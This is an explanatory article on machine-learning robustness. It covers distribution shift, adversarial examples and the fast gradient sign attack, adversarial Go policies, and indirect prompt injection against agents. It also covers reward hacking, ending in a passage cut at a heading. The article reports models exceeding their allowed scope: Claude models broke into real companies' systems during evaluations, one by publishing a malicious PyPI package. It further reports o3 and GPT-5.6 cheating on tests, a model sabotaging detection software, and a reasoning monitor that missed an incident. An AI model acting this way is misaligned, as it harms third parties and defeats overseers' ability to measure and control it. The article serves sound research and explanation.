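A detector with a good score can still be a poor alarm when unfamiliar inputs are rare. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, a detector that catches 80% of unfamiliar inputs and wrongly flags 10% of familiar ones (again, invented figures) will raise about a hundred false alarms for every unfamiliar input. Engineers can reduce false alarms by setting a stricter threshold, but the detector will then miss more unfamiliar inputs.

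Researchers have since improved on the method, but less than one might expect. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credited Hendrycks and Gimpel with coining the field's name and still rated their five-year-old detector as hard to beat for general purposes. The detector does worse when a model has many similar classes. Given a picture of a familiar dog, the model may split its confidence among several breeds, which makes the picture look unfamiliar. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) proposed using the highest raw score instead, before softmax turns it into a share, and this did better on two large image collections.

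### Fresh tests of old models

These experiments used inputs from plainly different sources. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) instead tested models on new inputs that they matched to the old ones as closely as they could. ImageNet is the thousand-category photograph collection behind the falling error rates that Dietterich reported. The researchers collected pictures from a similar period on the same photo-sharing site, gave paid workers the same kind of labelling task and assembled a new test set of 10,000 images. They did the same for CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes, with 2,000 new images. Then they ran a decade's worth of models on both new test sets.

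Every model did worse, with accuracy falling by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model dropped from 83% to 72%. The right answer was among its first five guesses 90% of the time, down from 96%, a drop that Recht and colleagues equated to about five years of progress in the field.

The researchers considered three explanations for the drop in scores. With 10,000 images, bad luck in the sample could account for a point or two at most. Developers might have tuned their models to the old test set over years of competition, but then the newest models, which had had the most tuning, should have dropped the most, and they dropped the least. The order of the models also hardly changed. The remaining explanation was a difference between the images themselves. When the researchers kept only the pictures that labellers found easiest, they recovered the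 original scores almost exactly. They concluded that even the best classifiers were very sensitive to small details of data cleaning.

Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, disputed how much of the drop needed explaining. The original team had matched the difficulty of old and new images using a small number of human judgements per picture, and noise in those judgements made the new images harder than intended. After correcting for this, Engstrom and colleagues estimated that only about 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence that models are fragile than it first appeared. It also gives more reason to think that p₀ is hard to reproduce, even on purpose.

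Because the ranking is stable, an engineer can at least pick the model with the best score. D'Amour and colleagues (2020) showed in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that this stops working when models score almost the same. They trained 50 copies of one image classifier on ImageNet, changing only the random numbers that training starts from. The copies scored almost the same on the standard test, but their scores varied much more on pixelated or low-contrast versions of the pictures. The researchers found a similar pattern in a system for detecting eye disease, where otherwise identical models differed most on images from a type of camera absent from the training data.

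One explanation is that the training data do not determine which model results. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well while relying on different features of the image, and training arrives at one of them more or less arbitrarily. The standard test cannot distinguish between them because its data come from the same source as the training data. An engineer who wants a more robust model has to test it on the particular change in inputs she expects.

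Epic, a large American supplier of electronic health records, sold hundreds of hospitals a model that warned staff of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong et al., 2021) tested the model on the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It found an AUROC, here the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without, of 63%, compared with the 76% to 83% the developer had reported. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, yet it raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

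The study does not isolate distribution shift as the cause. The two sides defined sepsis and its onset differently, which could explain part of the gap. But the software gave the hospitals no sign that anything was wrong. It produced scores every few minutes as usual, and it took outside researchers with access to the patients' outcomes to discover how poorly the scores predicted sepsis.

### When an exercise reached real companies

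Unlike a classifier, which picks from a fixed list, the language models behind current chatbots and agents write text, and their training data are so broad that engineers can seldom say which inputs are unfamiliar. Many of these models write out their reasoning before they act, so engineers can check whether the model has registered that a situation looks odd, a warning signal that the 2016 classifiers lacked. Incidents at Anthropic, the AI company that Dario Amodei now runs, showed that this signal can be very misleading.

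Anthropic tests its Claude models on "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its test runs for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models gained access to the systems of three real organisations. The instructions had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the exercises.

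The arrangement depended on the assumption that the test machines were isolated, which was false. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark call this kind of assumption φ in their discussion of safety proofs. Anthropic's first explanation was that the models had predictably misjudged the setting, because they had every reason to think that whatever they found was part of the exercise. It considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models.

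Anthropic's own July account did not fit that explanation in every case. Claude Opus 4.7, unable to reach its fictional target, found a real company with a matching name and took credentials and several hundred rows of data. In all four of its runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on, so its mistake was about permission rather than the facts. When Anthropic later replayed parts of these runs with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

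Claude Mythos 5 is the harder case. It published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install code. Fifteen real systems ran the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. When it encountered protection against automated sign-ups, it wrote that this "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it again concluded that the internet was simulated.

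In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) withdrew the July explanation as too strong, because it had relied on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. The paper showed each piece of evidence that Mythos 5 had received, on its own, to fresh copies of the same model. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the run itself, the model had clearly labelled about 1% that way. The comparison is not exact, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model could ignore evidence and did so for 27% of it. But it had described the other 72% as part of the simulation, so most of the gap remains.

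The model had the information and could interpret it, so its failure differed from that of the digit classifier, which had no category for noise. Anthropic called it biased reasoning, meaning the model tended to read evidence in whatever way let it continue. Further replays supported this explanation. Adding signs that the internet was real, just before the model committed to the PyPI plan, raised the share of replays in which it acknowledged the possibility from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it reached outside its test environment stayed at about 45%. A flat statement that the server was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by the original route, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped it 90% of the time when that was the last thing it had received, and 40% of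 the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

The third model, an internal research version, comes closest to an honest mistake. Its target had shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model then spent a long time testing whether the internet it could reach was real, decided that it was a complete replica, and broke into neighbouring systems that it took for other contestants' targets. Eventually it recognised the name of a real company and stopped. In July Anthropic had cited this as a hopeful sign, but when its researchers replayed the run from that point, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. When the instructions instead let it end a broken exercise without penalty, it quit every time within four steps of finding its target gone.

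The reports are therefore partly evidence of models misjudging their setting. False instructions started all these incidents, and one model may have been sincerely mistaken for most of its run. But the reports don't show that correct beliefs would have prevented the harm, since Opus 4.7 judged its setting correctly and attacked anyway. Similarly, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) noted that the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a test where it had internet access by design.

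The September findings warrant caution because Anthropic was investigating its own products, relied heavily on other language models to classify the results, and considered its attempts to read the models' internal states inconclusive. It has agreed to an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic also found a fourth incident, from January, that its July search had missed.

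The newer models do better, by Anthropic's account. In a simulated replica of such an exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Its successors, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, always after writing that the environment was simulated. They were right about the replica, so nobody can tell from it what they would do on the real internet. Anthropic admitted that its earlier tests had the old problem of leaving out the case that matters, because they had never included an exercise that gave mixed signs of whether it was real and had no solution within its scope.

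Engineers can use a second system to monitor the first, as Dietterich and Horvitz suggested in 2015. Anthropic tested its newer monitors on records of the incidents. The monitors that block dangerous actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led it to the same conclusion, that the internet was simulated.

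## Why can small, deliberate changes to an input defeat a model?

The digit classifier that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested gave confident answers to random noise, which nobody had designed to fool it. An attacker can do much better than noise by searching for a model's weak points, which natural changes in the data expose only by chance. An input that a person or program has altered, often imperceptibly, to make a model get it wrong is called an adversarial example.

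### Many small pushes in the same direction

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, tested an assumption that seemed almost too obvious to check: a network that recognises a photograph should also recognise a copy with invisible differences. For a given image x, they had a computer look for the smallest change r such that

f(x + r) = l,

where f(x + r) is the network's label for the altered image and l is a wrong label of their choosing. They found such a change for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In the examples they published, which they had picked at random, a leading image classifier of the time labelled every altered photograph an ostrich. On a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, the average change was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 steps in which an ordinary image file records brightness.

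The direction of a change to an input matters far more than its size. On handwritten digits, deliberate changes averaging about 0.06 in size reduced the accuracy of the same small networks to zero. Random noise of size 1 left their accuracy at 51%, even though it made the digits barely legible to a person.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, offered an explanation that starts with the simplest kind of model. A linear model multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results to get a score. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The best strategy is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract it wherever the weight is negative, so that every change pushes the score upward. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score rises by ε × m × n. For 10,000 inputs, weights of 0.01 and changes of 0.01,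 that is

0.01 × 0.01 × 10,000 = 1.

If the signs are random instead, most of the pushes cancel out, and the score typically moves by only

√10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01.

The deliberate change is a hundred times as effective as noise of the same size. This advantage equals √n, the square root of the number of inputs, so it is nearly 400 for a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, which consists of about 150,000 numbers. Under the softmax formula, raising one class's score by 1 multiplies its odds against any other class by about 2.7. Raising it by 5, which in this example takes changes of only 0.05 per input, multiplies them by about 150.

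Deep networks are not linear, but engineers build them largely from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. Goodfellow and his co-authors therefore treated a network as roughly linear in the neighbourhood of any one image. This gave them a quick recipe for an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

η = ε × sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)).

Here η is the change to the image, J is the cost that training tries to reduce, θ is the network's parameters, x is the image and y is its right label. The gradient ∇ₓJ describes how the cost would respond to a small change in each pixel, and the sign function keeps only the direction, up or down. Engineers use backpropagation in training to find how to change the parameters so that the cost falls, and an attacker can use the same calculation once to find how to change the pixels so that the cost rises.

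Goodfellow and colleagues used this method to alter images of handwritten digits. The changes were visible, but people could still read the digits. One network misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. These were silent failures, like the digit classifier's response to noise, but an attacker could produce them on demand.

The method for making these altered inputs has held up better than the explanation that networks are locally linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) traced how networks behave between an image and its altered copy, and found them less linear along the attacker's direction than along a random one. The paper argued that this refutes the assumption of local linearity. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021), a survey, describes a rival hypothesis: networks rely on patterns that do predict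 the right label in the training data but that people cannot perceive, so an attacker can change those patterns without a person noticing. If so, more training data of the same kind will not remove the weakness, because the same patterns predict the labels in the new data too. The survey found no consensus on the cause or the cure, and theorists were still working on the question in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

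### Attacks without access

These first attacks needed a copy of the network and control over every pixel. Attackers seldom have either, so the attacks seemed to pose little threat outside the laboratory. Two findings weakened that view.

In 2016 Alexey Kurakin, Ian Goodfellow and Samy Bengio printed altered images, photographed the prints with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. Many of the images still fooled it, although printing and photographing had blurred the carefully chosen pixel values. An attacker might therefore be able to put an adversarial example in front of a camera. Kurakin's group also tried the gradient-sign attack at scale on ImageNet. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that the classifier's first guess was wrong on 63% to 69% of the altered images, and that a sixteenfold increase in the size of the change made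 little difference.

In 2013, Szegedy and colleagues also found that adversarial examples transfer between models. They altered digits to fool a simple linear classifier and then showed them to a different network, which got 48% of them wrong. Random noise about twice as large caused an error rate of 5%. Transfer was much weaker between two similar networks with hidden layers, at 7% in one direction and 20% in the other. It also occurred between networks trained on entirely separate sets of examples. An attacker can therefore build a substitute model, find inputs that fool it and try them on a system whose parameters she has never seen. She may need only one of them to work, though many will fail.

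### Superhuman programs that lose to a simple trick

Image classifiers of that period still made mistakes that people did not, so their weakness to small, deliberate changes might have come from limited capability. Go is a way to test this, because the best programs play far better than any person. It also leaves little room for strange inputs, since an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained a second program, the adversary, to beat KataGo by playing only against a frozen copy of it. This took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won 97% of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that looked far enough ahead to outplay the best human professionals, but the adversary itself lost to ordinary amateurs.

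The adversary won by exploiting a blind spot. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them, and the adversary lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Looking further ahead helped KataGo, but the adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million continuations per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware.

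One of the researchers, a strong Go player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy himself. Without computer assistance, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Others later used the same approach against several other leading programs.

Brooks's hosts at DeepMind had said AlphaGo would fail on a slightly smaller board. The KataGo result is more troubling because the board was the standard size and every move was legal.

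KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired program, and the adversary began winning again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of KataGo and two other repairs. One was nine alternating rounds of attack and retraining. The other replaced KataGo's type of neural network, in case that design was at fault. The table gives the results of adversaries trained against each repaired program.

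| Repair | Continuations the program examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions, to May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| The same, to December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same, to May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and retraining | 65,536 | 42% |
| A different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

Most of these adversaries won with variations on the ring. The variations looked only subtly different to a human player and were no harder to defend against, but what the programs had learned about one kind of ring did not carry over to the next. The December 2023 version also lost 91% of games to an unrelated trick that made it needlessly give away two stones, although the trick worked less well when the program looked further ahead.

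Each repaired program could reliably beat the attacks it had trained on, and new attacks usually took more computing to find. One new adversary won 81% of its games against the program from the nine-round experiment when that program examined 512 continuations per move, but only 4% when it examined 4,096. Tseng and colleagues concluded that defending against a fixed attack takes little computing, and that training against a large enough collection of attacks might one day be sufficient. In their experiment, however, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them.

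With the network design ruled out, they suspected that the problem came from training the programs by having them play against themselves. A program trained this way seldom meets a strategy that it would not choose. What it learns depends on its opponents, as it did for the matchbox machine MENACE. Wang and his co-authors acknowledged that Go may be an unusual case, but the result disproves the general claim that a system becomes hard to fool once it is good enough at its task.

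### The record of defence

Adversarial training is the defence that has lasted for images. It involves generating adversarial examples during training and teaching the network their correct labels. Goodfellow and colleagues used it to cut errors on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, although the network's average confidence when it was wrong was still 81.4%. Training on randomly altered digits hardly helped, because random changes seldom move an input in a direction that causes errors.

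Aleksander Madry and colleagues turned this into a general method, which they presented in 2018. Engineers choose the parameters θ to minimise

the average, over examples (x, y), of the largest loss L(f(x + δ), y) that any permitted change δ can cause.

Loss measures how wrong the model's answer is. Finding the largest loss exactly is impractical, so the method approximates it with several small gradient steps instead of one large one. This makes training much slower. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that the usual ten-step version takes nine times as much computation per training step as ordinary training.

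Many defences that need less computation seemed to work, then failed when re-examined. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner studied nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker, which blocks the standard attack but leaves the weakness in place. They estimated the gradient in other ways and defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

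RobustBench, a public leaderboard, was a response to this confusion. It runs the same four attacks on every model and reports clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images the model gets right, and robust accuracy, the share it still gets right under attack. In a late-2020 listing, four defences proposed in 2019 and 2020 had robust accuracies between 0% and 1.35%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analysed a later version of the leaderboard, with entries up to 2024. The table shows results on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, when an attacker may change each colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps.

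| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.8% | 0% |
| Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Most robust in the late 2020 listing | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Most robust in Bunzel's analysis | 93.6% | 75.3% |

This is steady progress on a simple problem, but the defended networks are less accurate on ordinary pictures. The most robust network got 6.4% of them wrong, about 13 times the 0.5% error rate of the best undefended model in Bunzel's comparison. Part of that difference comes from network design. Among 41 defended networks whose exact design also had a published score with ordinary training, the defence lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by 7.9 percentage points on average.

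A robust accuracy of 100% may be the wrong target. Bartoldson and colleagues showed people the altered images that had fooled their best network and estimated that people would score only about 90% on the whole test. In roughly a tenth of cases, the attack had changed the picture so much that its original label no longer fitted. The study was small, but it suggests that the network's remaining gap is closer to 15 points than to 25. They also estimated that closing the gap with existing methods would take about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best chips then available.

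### How much the worst case matters

A sceptic can accept all of these results and still doubt that they matter much for safety. Few known accidents have come from altered images. The harmful changes are so rare among all possible changes that noise, weather and dirty lenses are very unlikely to produce them. Enthusiasts and professionals used KataGo from its release in 2019, but apparently nobody exploited its blind spot until researchers trained an adversary to look for it. People have blind spots too, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) compares adversarial examples to optical illusions and describes evidence that some images that fool networks also fool people who have very little time to look.

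The sceptic is right about many uses. Robust accuracy measures how often a model classifies inputs correctly when somebody always picks the worst nearby input, so it is a poor guide to how well a program that sorts holiday photographs works day to day. The most robust network in the table would be a bad choice for that program, because it would make more mistakes every day to resist attacks that nobody has a reason to carry out. By Amodei and colleagues' definition, a deliberately fooled classifier is also a security problem rather than an accident.

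However, the objection holds only if attackers are rare, have little to gain or cannot easily reach the model. That is a reasonable assumption for a photo sorter, but not for an AI agent that reads web pages and email.

### Instructions hidden in what an agent reads

A language model receives both its user's request and any documents it consults as text, and it cannot reliably tell which text it should take instructions from. An attacker can therefore write instructions into a web page, an email or a shared file, and an agent that reads them may follow them as if they came from its user. Researchers call this indirect prompt injection. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) explains that the attacker needs only to place content where the agent will read it, without access to the conversation. Chatbots that search the web face the same problem,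 but *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) notes that agents are more exposed because they draw on more sources, chain actions together and work with less supervision.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition to attack agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer. Its organisers worked with leading AI companies and government AI institutes. An attempt counted as a success only if the agent carried out a harmful action and met conditions about concealing it. The 464 participants made over 271,000 attempts against 13 models, and about 3% (8,648) succeeded. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%.

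Those rates might be lower in practice because the participants could see the whole conversation, which a real attacker usually cannot. But a real attacker can also easily try many times, and at a rate of 0.5%, one attempt in 200 succeeds. Earlier tests reported much higher rates, including 24% to 47% for GPT-4 in one benchmark and 50% to 80% for coding agents in another. Since the tests differed in what they counted as success, the lower figures alone are not enough to conclude that agents have become safer.

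The competition also produced a result much like the one from Go, in that robustness depended more on a model's family and how its developer had trained it than on how capable it was. Attacks that worked on the most robust models also worked on many others, so an attacker who finds one can reuse it. *NetInjectBench* (2026) cites work in which attackers got past several defences by adapting to them, as they did with the repairs to KataGo.

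The benchmark tests whether an agent that manages computer networks will refrain from an action when the only permission for it appears in material from an untrusted source. A person in that job would usually ask who wrote the permission. An agent that doesn't ask can misuse access its owner gave it for legitimate work, without anyone having to break in.

An agent that reads messages from strangers can meet an attacker's input during ordinary use. If someone asks an agent to deal with her email, anyone who can write to her can put text in front of it. An attacker might get an agent that only summarises messages to write a misleading summary. If the agent can also make payments or delete files, she could lose money or data through the same weakness.

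## Why do systems exploit flaws in their rewards, and does skill make it worse?

When KataGo lost its ring of stones, it failed at winning, which its developer had trained it to do. The losses were visible, and the developer could train on them. Reward hacking is harder to notice because the system scores highly on the objective its designers gave it while defeating what they intended. Training on that score won't correct the behaviour, and since the system is competently pursuing the wrong target, a more skilful one may do more harm.

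A robot vacuum cleaner that empties its container and cleans up the same dirt again is hacking its reward. So is the office robot that Amodei and colleagues imagined, if it is rewarded for seeing no mess and closes its eyes.

### Where the flaws come from

Amodei and colleagues traced reward hacking to six causes. One is that a system never observes its goal directly. Designers may want a clean office, but the robot perceives the office only through its sensors, so they reward it according to how much mess it sees. In theory, some reward defined over the robot's actions and observations always matches the real objective, but that reward often depends on long, complicated chains of events and is too hard to use. Designers therefore settle for a proxy that is easier to measure.

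Proxies are subject to Goodhart's law, an adage from economics that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A cleaning robot ordinarily uses more bleach when it cleans more, but if designers reward it for using bleach, it may pour the bleach down the drain. Feedback loops can also break the link between proxy and goal. If a program shows popular advertisements in larger type, the larger type attracts more clicks, and clicks become a poor measure of which advertisements people find useful.

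Other causes lie in how the agent and its reward are built. The more complicated an agent is, and the more strategies it can try, the more likely it is that one of them triggers a bug in the reward. Some goals are so abstract that designers need a neural network to judge whether they have been met, and an agent may find inputs that fool the network, much as altered pixels fool an image classifier. Finally, some sensor or chip has to compute the reward, so an agent with enough freedom of action could tamper with it to give itself the maximum reward, which researchers call wireheading. Amodei and colleagues worried most about cases where a person supplies the reward, because the agent would then have a reason to coerce or harm that person.

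"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" predicted that reward hacking would become more common as agents and their environments grew more complex. A simple calculation shows why. Suppose, using invented figures, that each strategy has a one in a thousand chance of exploiting a flaw, independently of the others. An agent that can try ten strategies has about a 1% chance of finding a flaw, and one that can try a thousand has about a 63% chance, even though the reward is equally faulty in both cases.

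### A boat that goes in circles

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, December 2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route rather than for progress. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the course, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

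Reward shaping gives a learner extra rewards along the way to guide it towards a distant goal. Google DeepMind (2020) explained that these rewards can change which behaviour is best unless they are "potential-based". A potential-based reward assigns a value to every position and gives the agent the difference when it moves from one to another. Around a closed loop the differences cancel, so circling earns nothing. The targets in the boat race gave points on every lap, so circling was rewarded.

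That repair works for helper rewards, but not for a main reward that is itself a proxy. A proxy is unhackable if no change in behaviour that raises its score can lower the true one. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (2022) proves that if an agent may adopt any behaviour, including random mixtures, then a proxy that doesn't rank all behaviour exactly as the true reward does is unhackable only if one of the two rewards is constant, and a constant reward is useless as a target. The theorem shows that a loophole exists, but not that training will find it. If the agent can choose only from a finite set of behaviours, useful unhackable proxies always exist.

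### What happens as agents improve

The boat race involved one game and one faulty reward. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) wrote nine faulty rewards for four simulations: road traffic, an epidemic, insulin treatment for diabetes and the video game Riverraid. To vary the agents' skill, they trained networks of different sizes on each reward, with the largest a hundred to ten thousand times the size of the smallest, and then scored them on the true goal.

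For five of the nine rewards, larger networks did better on the faulty reward and worse on the true goal. In four of those five, the change came suddenly at a certain size.

One of the sudden changes happened in a simulation of cars joining a motorway. The true goal was short journeys, and the faulty reward measured average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones learned to stop on the slip road and never merge. Suppose (again, invented figures) that 20 cars are driving at 30 metres per second, and that they slow to 28 when one more car joins them at that speed. The average speed is then 28. If the extra car stays parked, the average is

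20 × 30 ÷ 21 ≈ 28.6.

Parking earns more reward, though the passengers in the parked car never arrive.

The smaller networks behaved well only because they had not found this solution, and little in their results suggested it existed. Comparing the faulty reward with the true goal would not have helped much either, because the two had a clear positive correlation in most cases, including ones where hacking occurred. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect misbehaving agents automatically by comparing them with a smaller, trusted agent. Every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing scores 50%.

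Greater skill did not cause this harm with the other four rewards. In Riverraid, for example, one faulty reward paid the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better and also scored more points, because the game awards points for passing checkpoints. One of the five harmful cases is debatable. In the insulin simulation, the larger network lowered the patient's medical risk, but it counted as worse because the researchers took the true goal to be a cheap treatment for a patient with little money.

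### Too much of a good score

Pan and colleagues wrote their rewards by hand. Developers of language models can't write a formula for a good answer, so many train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They then train the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can train a language model this way before its answers get worse.

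Asking people to judge every answer would have been expensive, so the researchers used a large "gold" reward model instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller proxy models on most of those labels. They then optimised for a proxy's score and tracked the gold score.

The simplest way to optimise is called best-of-n. The language model writes n answers, and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Gao and colleagues converted n into a distance d from the model's original behaviour, using

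d² = ln n − (n − 1) ÷ n.

They found that the gold score follows

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where α describes how quickly the answers improve at first and β how strongly the proxy's flaws drag them down. The curve peaks at d = α ÷ 2β, where its height is α² ÷ 4β. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, it looks like this:

| Answers to choose from (n) | Distance (d) | Gold score (R) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
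| 10 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 100 | 1.90 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 2.87 | 0.81 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

In this example, picking from about 150 answers gives the best result, and picking from 60,000 gives a worse result than picking from ten. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout, so an engineer who watches only that score sees steady progress. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to 60,000, so it also fit data that weren't used to choose it. Reinforcement learning gave a slightly different formula, R(d) = d(α − β log d), which also rises and then falls.

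They suggested two reasons why the gains slow and then reverse. A proxy's scores are partly noise, so choosing the highest score partly means choosing lucky noise. If noise accounts for half of the variation, only half of any apparent gain is real. This slows the improvement but cannot reverse it. They attributed the decline mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training pairs, the proxy will keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. This is distribution shift again, but here the optimisation itself causes the shift.

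Gao and colleagues published the winning answers to one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy picked a sponge from ten attempts. From a hundred, it picked a remark about tornadoes and scored it almost four times as high. From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes, which the gold model rated slightly above the sponge. The gold model evidently had flaws of its own, and the researchers acknowledged that their experiment left out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want.

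Their results complicate the idea that skill makes things worse. A language model with 6 billion parameters over-optimised no more than one with 1.2 billion, and the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same distance. Over-optimisation was less severe with larger proxies and with proxies trained on more comparisons. Together with Pan's findings, this suggests that the danger depends on how hard a system searches relative to the quality of the measure, which developers can also improve. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes of language model. They also warned that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and that the law might not hold for models that can.

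*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) modeled how much extra data helps, and found that the achievable improvement grows roughly with the square root of log M, where M is the number of comparisons. Doubling the improvement means raising M to the fourth power, for example from a thousand comparisons to a trillion. The paper's experiments fitted this law closely, although a large model again stood in for the human judges. If the law holds for people, developers can get better measures by collecting more comparisons, but each further gain will take many more of them.

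### Cheating on tests

By 2025 evaluators were finding reward hacking in the most capable models on the market. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*, published that June, METR described how OpenAI's o3 model, when asked to write a faster program, wrote code that looked up the answer the scoring software had already computed and interfered with the timing. METR found reward hacking in about 30% of o3's runs on one set of AI research tasks and in under 1% on a set of more general software tasks. It suspected that o3 cheated more on the research tasks because the model could read the scoring code there.

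Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) tested whether learning to cheat affects the rest of a model's behaviour. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming exercises, then trained it on real exercises where cheating worked. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also gave misleading accounts of its goals and cooperated with imaginary criminals in unrelated tests. When asked to work on software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the software in 12% of attempts. The researchers had planted the knowledge and chosen exercises they knew to be vulnerable, so the study shows that learning to cheat can lead to wider misbehaviour, but not how often it does. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in those exercises, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour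 disappeared.

Cheating also spoils the measurements people use to judge a system. In June 2026 METR tried to estimate the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes in half of its attempts. METR (2026) defined cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. It detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software, and its time-horizon estimate depended on how it treated the cheating attempts.

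| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* gives the largest figure as nearly seven full-time working weeks. METR considered none of the three figures robust. It judged from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. It also cautioned that the wording of a task can affect how often a model cheats, so the model may not be the only cause of the high rate.

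### The attack on Hugging Face

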